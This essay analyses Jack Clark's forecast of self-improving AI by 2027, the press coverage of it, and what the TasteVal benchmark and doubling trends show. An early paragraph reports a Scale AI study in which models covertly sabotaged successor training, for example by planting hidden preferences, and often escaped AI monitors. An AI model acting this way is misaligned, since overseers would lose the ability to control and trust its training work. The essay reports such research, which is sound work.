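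In *Import AI 482*, Clark wrote that self-improvement would require, among other things, an AI that can improve the software that runs its own training. He was commenting on AscendGYM, a Chinese benchmark that tests how well models can speed up programs for Huawei's chips, and he called such tools "ingredients for Chinese RSI". This ability is a small part of the fourth premise, and progress on it is easy to measure.

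FrontierML, described in *Import AI 481*, covers more of that premise. It gives an agent a small budget and 21 machine-learning tasks, and the agent has to find the data, choose a design, rent computing power and train the model itself. With $200 per task, Opus 5.5 improved the average score by 58.8 points and a human researcher improved it by 66.1. With $10, the gains were 45.4 and 56 points. Opus 5.5 had beaten the experts on TasteVal, but it was still behind a person, though not far, when it had to do the whole job. Clark took the result as a sign that AI systems will be able to build themselves and also outsource parts of the work.

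In his comments on Mirendil, AscendGYM and FrontierML, Clark did not give a new number for the 2027 forecast or reply to its critics. He did report a reason for laboratories to hesitate. Researchers at Scale AI had asked models to do a harmless job in training a successor while secretly pursuing a harmful aim, such as giving the new model a hidden preference. The models achieved the secret aim in 180 of 374 attempts, and the AI monitors missed many of the attacks.

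## How newspapers and websites reported the forecast

Clark's forecast was a single sentence in the third item of a newsletter. Reporters covering it had to convey "more likely" and "become possible" in a headline and explain a benchmark that few readers had heard of. Some articles did this better in the text than in the headline.

Reporters also had to pick the forecast out of an issue with mixed news about AI. Clark began the issue with Humanity's Sixth Sense, a benchmark of 522 questions about things that a picture or video implies but doesn't show, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. People scored 93.1, and the best AI system, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6. A reporter writing about self-improvement could reasonably leave out the benchmark, since planning a training experiment takes little visual reasoning.

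### The Decoder

The Decoder, a German website about AI, headlined its report "Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark moves his prediction for self-improving AI forward to 2027". The report was online by 25 October, when a Brazilian site linked to it. The headline rightly presents the forecast as Clark's own and calls it a prediction, but "forward to 2027" misleadingly suggests that one date has replaced another.

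The Decoder's report on Clark's May essay included the 30% chance he then gave to self-improving AI in 2027. A reader who saw only the October headline would probably assume he had previously ruled out 2027.

Clark is partly to blame for this, because a reporter who wrote "from 2028 to 2027" was following Clark's rough summary of the May forecast. A sentence about the May odds would have fixed the problem.

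### Patrika

Three days after the newsletter, Patrika, a large Hindi newspaper in India, reported the forecast in *रिकर्सिव सेल्फ-इम्प्रूवमेंट* (2026). The reporter, Pushpankar Piyush, wrote that by Clark's new estimate, AI's ability to turn itself into better AI without human help could become a reality by 2027. This is close to Clark's forecast, which was also about what a system can do.

The word "could" doesn't show that Clark's forecast changed, however. An event with a 30% chance could happen, so the sentence would have been just as true in May. Piyush conveys the change by adding that the new estimate is a full year earlier than the old one, but Clark didn't write that, and his view may have shifted by much less.

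Piyush then uses the strict sense of recursive self-improvement, explains it in three clear steps, and tells readers that it is possible but has not happened yet.

His account of the benchmark is weaker. He writes that Opus 5.5 reportedly performed at the level of 24 human scientists, at a thirtieth of their cost. The experts did not work as a team, although a reader could easily take his wording to mean that one model did the work of a team of 24. Jaffe and Sherburn kept only the best attempt at each of the eight tasks, so the comparison included results from at most eight of the 24 people.

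This reading of the sentence makes the model look more expensive than it was, as well as more productive. The figure of one thirtieth compares the cost of one run by the model, $282, with that of one run by an expert, $9,123. Twenty-four expert runs at the average price would cost about $219,000, and a thirtieth of that is about $7,300, roughly 26 times the cost of a run by Opus 5.5.

Patrika's only hedge on this result is "reportedly", which marks the claim as someone else's but doesn't show how uncertain it is. The article omits the compute multiplier and its interval, which readers would need to judge that. Patrika reports that AI's "experimental research ability" doubles every three months but doesn't explain what is being counted. Piyush at least kept the word "experimental", which Clark dropped in places, but lost the idea of taste. The article never uses the term "research taste",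 and the benchmark's name in Hindi, टेस्टवल, can equally be read as "Testval".

Three other statements go beyond the evidence:

- Piyush writes that RSI would free technological progress completely from the limits of the human mind. Favaro and Clark had written in June that the pace would then depend on the supply of computing power, so progress would still have a limit, just a different one.
- He warns that AI could advance by several generations in a day, leaving human scientists no time to understand it. Clark's forecast is about whether a system could build a successor, with no claim about how quickly. Even the small training problems in TasteVal came with a budget of 40 hours on a chip.
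- He writes that AI's creative solutions to hard mathematical problems have proved that it is developing logical thinking and no longer just follows instructions. Clark's own wording had been much more cautious.

Piyush names no source for the forecast and does not quote Clark. The article's link between mathematics and creativity is part of Clark's argument but is missing from the abstract of the TasteVal paper, so Piyush had probably read either the newsletter or another report based on it. The article's figures do not show which, because they were available from several places by then.

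The section on dangers is attributed to unnamed "experts". The fear that safety work will fall behind is common and serious, but without names readers can't tell whether anyone said this about Clark's forecast or whether it is general background.

### Reports from Bangkok

Clark also made international news that week for other reasons. On 16 October, the day before his lecture, he spoke at an event during the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The news agency AFP covered it, and the business site of the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo ran the story as C-Level's *Executivo da Anthropic compara IA sem regras a carro de corrida* (2026). The headline and opening are about regulation. Clark said it struck him that the toys he buys for his children are more regulated than the "literal superintelligence" he works with. He compared letting AI companies operate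 without strict laws to letting a racing car with no brakes loose on the streets at night.

Taken literally, Clark's remark about toys is bolder than his forecast. A superintelligence in the usual sense far exceeds people at nearly everything, presumably including building AI models, and Clark had just written that this ability would more likely become possible in 2027. He was arguing for regulation, and the remark is probably best read as emphasis. But AFP put it in the first sentence of its story, without a definition of superintelligence or the more careful forecast beside it.

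A Chinese profile, 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), appeared two days later on the news site of Phoenix, a Hong Kong media group. It starts from Clark's statement in the lecture that the singularity has arrived. It reports that he pictures one human scientist leading hundreds or thousands of AI scientists, and a billion virtual researchers, compared with about ten million human researchers today. A person is still in charge in this picture, which is much closer to the automated research that Favaro and Clark described in June than to a model that builds its successor alone.

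The profile includes the 12 October issue only as an illustration, captioned as the newsletter's latest, in a passage about how Clark still writes every week despite his fortune. The profile is mainly about how he got rich by foreseeing the rise of AI. As a Bloomberg reporter, he charted research results and found that separate fields were improving at similar exponential rates. He also noticed that nearly all researchers used Nvidia's chips and wanted to write about it, but the article never ran. His editor, Alistair Barr, tried to talk him out of leaving for OpenAI and later admitted he was wrong. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, recalled that when he was a doctoral student, Clark was the only journalist he kept answering, because Clark actually read the papers.

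字母榜 writes that Clark is increasingly worried because predictions about AI's growing abilities keep coming true. His record deserves some weight, since someone who saw in 2015 that several trends were exponential, and gave up a secure job because of it, is probably better than most people at reading a chart like TasteVal's. But it is weaker evidence for the date he predicts, because his early bet was that AI would keep improving, and he could be right about that without knowing when it would be able to do any particular thing. His record also looks this good partly because journalists profile the people whose bets turned out to be right.

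AFP and 字母榜 had livelier material from Clark that week, so their two articles don't show that the international press ignored the revised forecast. In May, by contrast, the forecast itself had been news for Axios, a large American outlet, which interviewed Clark and asked whether the world would still need AI companies once AI was building itself. He answered that Anthropic and other AI companies would steer the technology towards hard problems in fields such as biology, medicine and robotics, and gave cancer research as an example.

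Axios was not always careful either. Anthropic had promised to publish more "detailed information" about how AI tools had sped up its work, and ideas about what self-improvement might mean. Axios "translated" this as a promise to tell the public when the machine starts building itself. That is a much bigger commitment, since Anthropic could keep its actual promise without ever announcing such a moment.

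### TecStudio and Exame

The Brazilian technology site TecStudio published its report on 25 October, nearly two weeks after the newsletter. Rockweew (2026), in *Capacidade de pesquisa de IA dobra a cada 3 meses*, explained the benchmark far more fully than Patrika had, but the headline was much worse. It translates roughly as "AI's research ability doubles every 3 months, and Anthropic brings self-improvement forward to 2027".

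The second half of the headline attributes Clark's opinion to Anthropic, although Favaro and Clark had given no date when they wrote for the company in June. It also leaves out the word "forecast", so readers could take it to mean that Anthropic has rescheduled a project. Rockweew corrects the mistake in the line under the headline, which says that Clark "sees self-improvement as possible in 2027". This is close to what he wrote, and the summary calls it his forecast.

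The first half of the headline has a different problem, because only the compute multiplier doubled every three months. The data equally support "every 15 months" if the measure is the models' final scores. Jaffe and Sherburn also give the three-month figure an interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months, which Rockweew omits. Over a year, that range corresponds to growth of anywhere from about fivefold to more than a hundredfold.

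The text is good on most other points. Rockweew (a pseudonym) explains that TasteVal doesn't test one part of research taste, choosing what to investigate, because the model is handed the question "on a platter". Rockweew correctly describes the tasks, the separate coding agent and the expert baseline, gives the interval for Opus 5.5, and points out that the model's lead over people would be slim at the lower end.

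Rockweew also reports a caveat from the paper that is missing from both Patrika's report and the abstract. The benchmark may overstate how fast research taste is improving, because its tasks are cheap and quick to check, and AI laboratories can most easily improve their models on such tasks. This caveat is among the most useful things a general reader could learn about the three-month trend, but it unfortunately appears far below the headline.

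The article is a little less exact about Clark. It says that the doubling led him to move his forecast and that RSI "may arrive as early as 2027". But Clark had cited mathematics as well as TasteVal, and he wrote only about RSI becoming possible.

Rockweew seems to have relied at least partly on The Decoder. Its chart of the results credits and links to The Decoder's report, and its account of the benchmark does not link to the paper. This reliance did little harm, since Rockweew's article describes the experiment more accurately than the article that credits no source.

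The Brazilian business magazine Exame also reported the forecast, but objected that planning experiments is not the same as developing a successor. Its objection is broader than Rockweew's, which was about who chooses the problem.

### The reports side by side

The table compares the newsletter with the reports in Patrika and TecStudio.

| | Clark, 12 October | Patrika, 15 October | Rockweew, 25 October |
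|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the forecast | Full RSI "more likely" to "become possible in 2027" | The ability could become a reality by 2027 | RSI may arrive as early as 2027 |
| Earlier forecast | More likely in 2028 | 2028, a full year later | 2028 |
| Probability | None | None | None in the headline, summary or introduction |
| Compute multiplier | 2.30, with interval | Not mentioned | 2.3, with interval |
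| Doubling time | Three months, with interval | Three months | Three months |
| Human comparison | Experts recently at leading AI organisations | "Level of 24 human scientists" | Best attempt at each task by 24 experts |
| Limits mentioned | The research problem is fixed | RSI is still only a possibility | Problem supplied to the model; wide interval; tasks easy to check |
| Stated source | P-Zero's account | None | The Decoder, for the chart |

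The most important omission in the coverage is a probability. Clark gave no new number in the newsletter, but reporters could have asked him for one. Without it, readers cannot tell how much he changed his mind, and the phrase "from 2028 to 2027" suggests a large change.

The coverage also lacks independent comment. Patrika doesn't name its experts, and Rockweew cites only P-Zero and the paper when explaining the benchmark. The Decoder's report in May, by contrast, included Herbie Bradley's objections. Reporters could have asked Bradley in October whether the TasteVal results had changed his mind, since he had doubted models' research taste and had then commented on a draft of the paper.

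### Anthropic's own warning in November

On 3 November, two Latin American sites reported a statement from Anthropic. Samaniego (2026) wrote in *Anthropic advierte que podría estar cerca de que la IA se mejore*, for the Argentine site Cultura Geek, that the company had told the SEC, the US securities regulator, that it might soon cross a key threshold in self-improvement. Antonelli (2026) reported in *Anthropic diz que IA pode acelerar o próprio desenvolvimento*, for the Brazilian site Olhar Digital, that Anthropic might be close to recursive self-improvement and was considering changes to its safety policies.

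The two headlines describe different events. Samaniego's is about AI that improves "by itself", which is close to the strict sense of RSI. Antonelli defines RSI as the stage at which AI speeds up its own development, and by that definition Anthropic had passed the threshold months earlier, when Claude was already writing most of the company's code. Brazilian readers of TecStudio in October and Olhar Digital in November would have seen RSI used both for a successor built by AI and for faster work by engineers.

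These articles report a different kind of statement from Clark's forecast, so they are neither further coverage of it nor confirmation. A company that sells shares to the public has legal reasons to warn investors about anything that might plausibly happen, so "might soon" in a filing commits it to much less than Clark's preference for 2027. Still, the warning came from Anthropic itself, so these articles were correct to name the company, unlike TecStudio's headline nine days earlier.

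## Whether TasteVal measures research taste

Clark took TasteVal as a sign that AI was developing the creative intuitions of good scientists. Researchers had begun to dispute the word "taste" on 6 October, the day after the paper came out and six days before his forecast. David Pfau, a machine-learning researcher, objected to P-Zero's definition. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who studies AI alignment at MIT, said the benchmark measured metric optimisation, which means getting a given score as high as possible. Both were responding to TasteVal, not to Clark, but his argument depends on whether TasteVal measures taste, because a model can be very good at raising a score that someone else has chosen without being creative.

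### The untested choice of problems

TasteVal leaves out the first part of research taste, picking interesting problems. Jaffe and Sherburn list this among the "significant aspects of taste" that they do not measure, and they put "experimental" in the paper's title.

Other people easily leave out the qualification. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, the political scientists Hall and Myers (2026) described the trend as a doubling of AI's ability to "self-direct research". A model in TasteVal directs its own experiments but can't abandon a dull problem for a better one.

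The multilingual example task shows how much this excludes. Its language model has about 33.5 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A researcher who could choose the question might doubt that results from such a small model would hold for a large one, or might decide that the computing power would be better used on another question. Many scientists would call this judgment about what to study the most important part of taste, but TasteVal gives no credit for it.

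The omission has a good practical reason. A single score can rank people who work on the same problem, but not people who choose different ones, and it may take years to find out who chose well. *TastyBench*, an attempt from December 2025, estimated a project's value from how quickly papers gather citations, but described that measure as flawed.

In SnyderBench, published on 23 November, Hall and Myers tried another approach in political economy, comparing AI systems with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. This is what you would expect if TasteVal tests the part of taste that AI is best at. But a model could fail to improve on a leading scholar's questions and still choose questions as well as an ordinary researcher does.

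Evidence from computer science suggests a slightly different conclusion. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas, and compared the proposals with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The models matched the researchers in broad directions but fell far behind them in concrete approaches.

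That looks like the reverse of the SnyderBench result, where the models were better at design than at choosing questions. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because most fields continue their existing work, so a broad direction is fairly easy to guess. *IdeaTaste* also rewards resemblance to what people did, so a brilliant proposal that nobody pursued in 2026 would count as a miss.

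Variety is a separate concern. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen et al., 2026) found that strong models produce a range of reasonable ideas, but that this range is narrower than people's and systematically shifted away from human taste. If that holds in AI laboratories, a thousand copies of one model would explore a much narrower range of ideas than a thousand researchers.

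### Judging research proposals

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, published in August, comes closer to testing the choice of problems in AI research. It tests whether a model can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart.

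Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Every other model scored within the range expected from guessing, including Opus 5, which is apparently the model that TasteVal lists as Opus 5.0, with a compute multiplier of 1.29. So a model can run experiments about as efficiently as the best experts and still be close to chance at predicting which proposals researchers will prefer.

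The gap between 60% and 77% is less certain than it looks. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and the 77% does not come from people taking the same test as the models. For each proposal in a pair, Baig and colleagues randomly drew a score from one of the two researchers who had not discussed it with the original rater, then checked whether the drawn scores favored the same proposal as the original rater's. A more common measure, which requires another researcher to have scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

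Researchers also agreed much less before the filtering. When Baig and colleagues included judgements at every level of confidence and used the scores from before the discussions, researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for confident judgements made after discussion, and rose again with the two-point gap. The 77% therefore describes human taste on the clearest cases. On a typical pair of proposals, one experienced researcher's judgement would be a poor predictor of another's.

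Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with taste. Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite being instructed not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same set-up, it was right on about a quarter of the other 18. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Better prompting might therefore close a good part of the gap.

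A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post by Baig and colleagues thought that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which matches the paper's schedule of 90 minutes of reading and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals. Fable 5 had no web search and wrote relatively little. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at low effort, but none of the other models tested in this way improved consistently with more effort.

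TASTE also has a weakness that TasteVal avoids. It grades models against researchers' opinions of proposals that nobody carried out, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have been right. In TasteVal, the experiments are carried out, and bad ideas produce bad scores. But neither benchmark lets a model choose a problem, work on it and find out whether it was worth choosing.

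### Metric optimisation

Hadfield-Menell's description fits the TasteVal tasks quite well. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to verify, and scoring typically takes under ten minutes. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls problems like these "number-go-up tasks" and links to TasteVal as an existing benchmark for self-improvement. frmsaul argues that even if AI took over such tasks completely, people would still have to decide which metrics are worth maximising and why.

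Still, raising a score efficiently can take judgement. A participant has many more ideas than it can test, so it has to guess which experiments will be informative. Older models chose badly, often making one valid submission and then only varying its settings. That is close to pure metric optimisation, and they scored very poorly. Newer models keep finding improvements for longer. After the first 30 hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still improved on their hidden test score, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. It is reasonable to call this skill at choosing experiments experimental taste, as distinct from creative intuition.

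Jaffe and Sherburn tested more directly how much the models rely on a visible score by hiding the scoring on four tasks. Opus 5.0 kept 49% of its ordinary compute multiplier (95% confidence interval 19% to 104%), and the older Opus 4.5 kept 40% (13% to 110%). Both intervals just include 100%, which would mean no drop, but a real drop is still more likely because both models lost about half and the work should be harder without a score.

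It is much less clear that the models depend on a score more than people do. No expert attempted the tasks with the scoring hidden, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with experts who could see their scores. If the experts would also have needed twice the computing without scores, then hiding the scores would not have made the models perform worse relative to the experts.

Without a score, both models built their own evaluation sets in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, which often predicted the hidden score badly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled what it guessed the hidden data to be. Deciding how to measure progress is part of research, and a system that only optimised a given metric would never have to do it. Opus 5.0 did this more sensibly than Opus 4.5, though it was still less efficient than when it had a score.

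The models' handling of random variation counts more clearly against them. Unlike the strongest experts, Fable 5.1 rarely checked whether a gain was just luck, and interpreting results is part of taste on any definition, including P-Zero's. This weakness seems to have hurt the best models little in TasteVal, since they were among the best at picking which of their submissions would do well on the hidden test. But Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to have scores that vary little by chance. A model that rarely checks for luck could waste a lot of money where results vary more and each run is expensive.

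Jaffe and Sherburn also tested something close to what scientists call intuition, which is knowing roughly how an experiment will turn out before running it. They gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal runs, along with the earlier results from each run, and asked them to predict each experiment's validation score. Repeating the last score gives an error of 0.608 on their scale, and random variation makes an error below about 0.211 impossible. Models have closed half of that gap, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by October 2030. This shows real foresight, but it is hard to say whether it is better than an expert's because there are no human results for comparison.

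### How novel the submissions were

The most direct evidence on creativity comes from Jaffe and Sherburn's check of whether the models' ideas were new. They sorted submissions into four classes:

- **Tuned:** the submission follows an existing recipe or an obvious standard approach, perhaps with different settings.
- **Composed:** it combines published components in a way that nobody has published, but uses each one essentially as it was.
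- **Modified:** it changes the structure of at least one borrowed component.
- **Invented:** it has at least one structural component that does not exist in the literature.

In the multilingual task, for example, trying several learning rates would count as Tuned. Combining a published quality filter with a published rule for balancing languages would count as Composed, if nobody had combined them before. Redesigning the filter to score single lines instead of whole pages might count as Modified. An Invented submission would need an unprecedented way of selecting text.

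Fable 5.0 did the sorting and could search the web for earlier work. It classed none of the 540 official submissions as Invented. These came in equal numbers from 18 models and from their weaker, middling and stronger runs. It also found no inventions among about 1,600 further experiments, which included failed and rejected ones because a model might have had a bold idea and dropped it when it failed.

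These results are strong evidence that the models weren't inventive on TasteVal, but they don't establish that the models can't invent. A model that invents something in one submission out of ten, on average, would still have about a 4% chance of inventing nothing in its 30 submissions. The larger sample makes such a high rate unlikely for the strongest runs. The standard for invention is also strict, because a labeller that searches the whole literature for a precedent will often find one.

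The human results make the zero harder to interpret, because the experts invented nothing either. Of their official submissions, 20% were Tuned, 72% were Composed and 8% (about two submissions from 24 experts) were Modified.

The tasks probably explain much of why the experts invented nothing. Participants trying to raise a score on a limited budget have little reason to risk an untried component when a good combination of known ones will do. P-Zero also paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reviewing the relevant research beforehand, which may have encouraged them to build from published parts. A test in which leading researchers invent nothing is a poor way to find out whether machines can invent. This limitation undercuts Clark's use of the benchmark more than the models' own lack of inventions does.

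The lower classes do show a change, with mostly Tuned submissions in runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5 and mostly Composed ones above that. No model before OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had more than one Modified submission in 30. The better models therefore do more than adjust settings, and the newest sometimes alter the methods they borrow. TasteVal would have supported Clark well if he had written that AI was getting better at combining and adapting known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute the progress to "shallow and moderate optimization", and they saw no surprising borrowings from other fields even in the strongest submissions.

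### Invention or skilled recombination

How much this matters for self-improvement depends on how AI research advances. In May, Clark had argued that most AI research is methodical and that fairly uncreative systems might be able to improve themselves. The experts' submissions fit that view, at least for small problems, since nearly three-quarters of them combined old parts in new ways.

Even famous inventions recombine a lot of earlier work. The transformer used attention and residual connections, both already published, but it changed how attention worked and built the whole model around it. It would count as at least Modified, and people could argue about whether it was Invented. A laboratory that can run thousands of experiments may not need to settle the question, because the next experiment can use a successful modification as a known component.

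A serious counterargument is that recombination needs existing ideas to combine, and so far people have provided nearly all of them. An AI system could make rapid progress by trying combinations that researchers never had time for, then slow down as the good combinations run out. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress on their benchmark may slow if it comes to require novel ideas. They also note that some forecasts treat novel ideas, rather than incremental optimisation, as the key to self-sustaining AI progress.

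An AI system may well need less invention to build one successor than to sustain a long series of them. To build a somewhat better model, it could use methods that already work and the many combinations of them still untested. Each later generation would have fewer easy gains left, unless earlier ones had added new methods. On the TasteVal evidence, "full RSI" is therefore easier to defend if it means a single autonomous step than if it means improvement that continues for many generations.

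Clark's October argument would have been stronger if he had used TasteVal to support what he wrote in May. He could have said that AI was becoming very efficient at the uncreative work that makes up most of the field, so a lack of creativity was a weaker reason to doubt self-improving AI in 2027 than he had thought. He would still have had to explain how a system that is good at combining methods would choose which problems to apply them to.

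## Whether the three-month doubling supports a 2027 date

A TasteVal score doesn't imply a date, so Clark needed a rate of improvement to predict a particular year, and the one he quoted made headlines. Jaffe and Sherburn's estimate of a three-month doubling time has a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Before December 2025, the compute multiplier had doubled every 14.0 months.

### How the break was located

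Jaffe and Sherburn fitted the trend to 17 models, from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, excluding three that were not at the frontier when released. A single exponential curve fitted badly, because the oldest and newest models scored above it and those in between scored below, as you would expect if growth had been slow and then fast. So they tried splitting the data at each release date that left at least three models on either side, and fitted a separate curve to each part.

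The best split was at 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Two curves explained 96% of the variation, while a single curve explained 82%. Because a search for the best split always finds one, even when there is no real break, Jaffe and Sherburn ran the same search on 3,000 simulated series without a break. Fewer than one in a thousand gave as strong a result.

The date of the break is less certain than the break itself. Resampling the tasks and runs put the break on 11 December in only 48% of the samples, and mostly on nearby releases in the rest. The interval for the doubling time after the break, 1.7 to 5.0 months, allows for this uncertainty. It lies entirely below the interval for the earlier doubling time, 6.6 to 54 months, which is wide because only six models cover those two and a half years.

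Opus 5.5, the newest model in the data, came little more than nine months after GPT-5.2. In that time the multiplier rose from 0.28 to 2.30, or about three doublings. The rise was uneven, with GPT-5.4 scoring lower than the older GPT-5.2. Without the two newest models, the doubling time is still about three months, although the break is then statistically clear in only 82% of the samples. The recent acceleration on these eight tasks is therefore fairly well established, but nine months of data is a short basis for projecting the next fifteen.

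### Another year at the same rate

Small differences in the doubling time lead to very large differences after a year. The table starts from the 2.30 that Opus 5.5 scored in September 2026.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Multiplier in September 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months (low end of the interval) | About 130-fold | About 310 |
| 3.0 months (central estimate) | 16-fold | About 37 |
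| 5.0 months (high end of the interval) | About 5-fold | About 12 |
| 14.0 months (rate before the break) | 1.8-fold | About 4 |

Nobody has shown that a model needs a multiplier of 10 or 40 to build its successor, or that any multiplier would be enough. The trend would still be useful if it showed that models were about to pass every plausible threshold, but it probably cannot continue that far on tasks like these.

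A multiplier of 37 would mean that the model needed only about 65 minutes of computing to match what an expert achieved in 40 hours. In the best human runs, each proposed experiment averaged about 50 minutes of computing. Unless its experiments were much shorter, the model would have time for only one or two and would have to know nearly everything else in advance. But at their current pace, models will not come close to the best possible predictions of experimental results until about 2030.

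Jaffe and Sherburn can extend the scale by adding stronger reference models, as they did with Opus 5.0. This would remove the need to observe a model doing a 40-hour job in an hour, but it would be harder to say what a multiplier of 37 meant for real research.

### Why the final scores show no acceleration

The performance multiplier has an estimated doubling time of 14.6 months (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 29.8 months). Jaffe and Sherburn searched for a break in this trend the same way and again found one at December 2025, but it could have been chance (p = 0.12), so they kept a single trend.

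Both figures come from the same runs, and they are compatible because progress within a run slows down. Suppose an expert reaches 80% of the final score after 5 hours and 100% after 40. A model that takes 40 hours to reach 80% has a compute multiplier of 5/40, or about 0.13. If its successor also reaches 100% after 40 hours, the multiplier rises eightfold to 1, while the final score rises by a quarter.

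Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier rose about ninefold and the performance multiplier about threefold. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, but the performance multiplier rose only 1.6-fold, from 0.70 to 1.14. Some of the acceleration may therefore have come from models reaching the range where experts progress slowly, so a slightly better score corresponds to many more hours of expert work. This effect is hard to separate from a real speed-up in the models' improvement because the performance multiplier is also noisy.

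Gregory Lewis, a writer on forecasting and global risks, objects more generally to arguments from such curves. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, like degrees Celsius, so whether AI seems to be improving exponentially depends on what people chose to measure. The compute multiplier partly avoids this problem, because an hour on an H100 is a real unit and halving the hours is a definite saving. But it measures savings on work that both the model and the expert can do. Clark's forecast is about whether a model can do a job that no model has yet done alone, and the slower trend in final scores seems at least as relevant to that question.

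### Reasons the rate could be wrong

Many weaknesses of TasteVal affect models' scores more than how fast those scores rise. If the tasks are twice as easy for AI as real research, every model's multiplier is too high, but the doubling time stays the same. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore list the biases in the rate separately. Two of them, the untested choice of problems and the lack of new ideas, could make the rate too high.

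Two other factors would make the estimate too low. TasteVal allows one experiment at a time, whereas AI companies run many in parallel, and Jaffe and Sherburn think models are probably improving faster at using parallel computing. Companies may also not yet be training their models directly for research taste, and progress could speed up if they start.

The test with hidden scoring gives a little evidence that the rate holds for less tidy problems, where a model has to work out for itself what counts as success. Opus 5.0 was about eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5 when both could see their scores, and about nine times when neither could. This comparison covers only two models on four tasks.

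The results suggest another reason for caution when compared with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for general capability. The compute multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index before GPT-5.2 and with every 4.6 points afterwards. Combined with the doubling times in months, this implies that the best models gained about 13 points a year before GPT-5.2 and about 18 after it. General progress thus sped up by roughly a third while progress on TasteVal sped up nearly fivefold, so most of the acceleration is specific to this kind of task.

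That fits what Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found when it looked for acceleration elsewhere. Progress had sped up on three measures, all mainly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models by reinforcement learning (rewarding them for correct results). Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth, a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2, but had too little early data to be sure. TasteVal's tasks are also easy to check, unlike the training of a frontier model.

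### The trend inside forecasting models

Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI assistance speeds up research. Better taste gets more progress from the same experiments, that progress produces more capable models, and those models have better taste. The model's creators use the term "taste-only singularity" for the case where improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI's contribution to research take less time than the last.

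Whether a taste-only singularity happens depends heavily on how much taste improves with each gain in general capability. In the settings that Daniel Kokotajlo chose in August 2026, taste doubles about every 8 ECI points. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced that figure with their own, 4.6 points, and ran 10,000 simulations. The share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from 2030.5 to 2028.9, and the chance of it arriving before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%.

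The uncertainty in the input alone justifies calling the calculation a naive extrapolation, as they do. The 95% confidence interval for the 4.6 points runs from 3.1 to 8.8, which includes Kokotajlo's original 8. Most values in that range would bring his dates forward, but the TasteVal data are also compatible with leaving them unchanged. The calculation also assumes that the results carry over to frontier research.

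Superintelligence is also a different milestone from Clark's. An AI that could build a somewhat better successor might still fall far short of superintelligence, so it would probably come first. A median of late 2028 for superintelligence fits with successor-building AI in 2027, but the simulation isn't evidence for that year. In the model, taste matters most after AI has taken over coding completely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates when that will happen by other means, mainly how much AI already speeds up software engineers.

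Jaffe and Sherburn's second calculation depends even more on its assumptions. *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, models when AI could keep algorithmic progress accelerating by itself. For this to happen in their model, each ECI point has to increase research effort by more than about 15%, but they estimated the actual gain at about 9%. They left out research taste, which Jaffe and Sherburn added as a second source of gains. On the TasteVal trend, each ECI point makes experimental computing go about 15% further, though this benefits only the share of spending that goes on AI-directed experiments. With this addition, progress sustains itself for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to better researchers.

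However, this holds only in a laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of the plausible range, and it fails altogether once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. The calculation is interesting as an account of what might follow full automation, but it can't help predict when full automation will happen because it starts from that point.

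### Measurements published after Clark's forecast

In November, METR updated the time horizon, the measure of task length that Clark had cited in May. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling about every 3.6 months and a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models. This doubling rate is close to TasteVal's and comes from a different and larger set of tasks, so the three-month figure is no longer an isolated result.

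If that trend continues, the horizon will be about 350 hours at the end of 2027, or roughly two months of full-time work. Building a frontier model takes large teams many times that long. They split the work into parts, and AI agents could do the same, but at a 50% success rate an agent or person would have to find the parts that failed.

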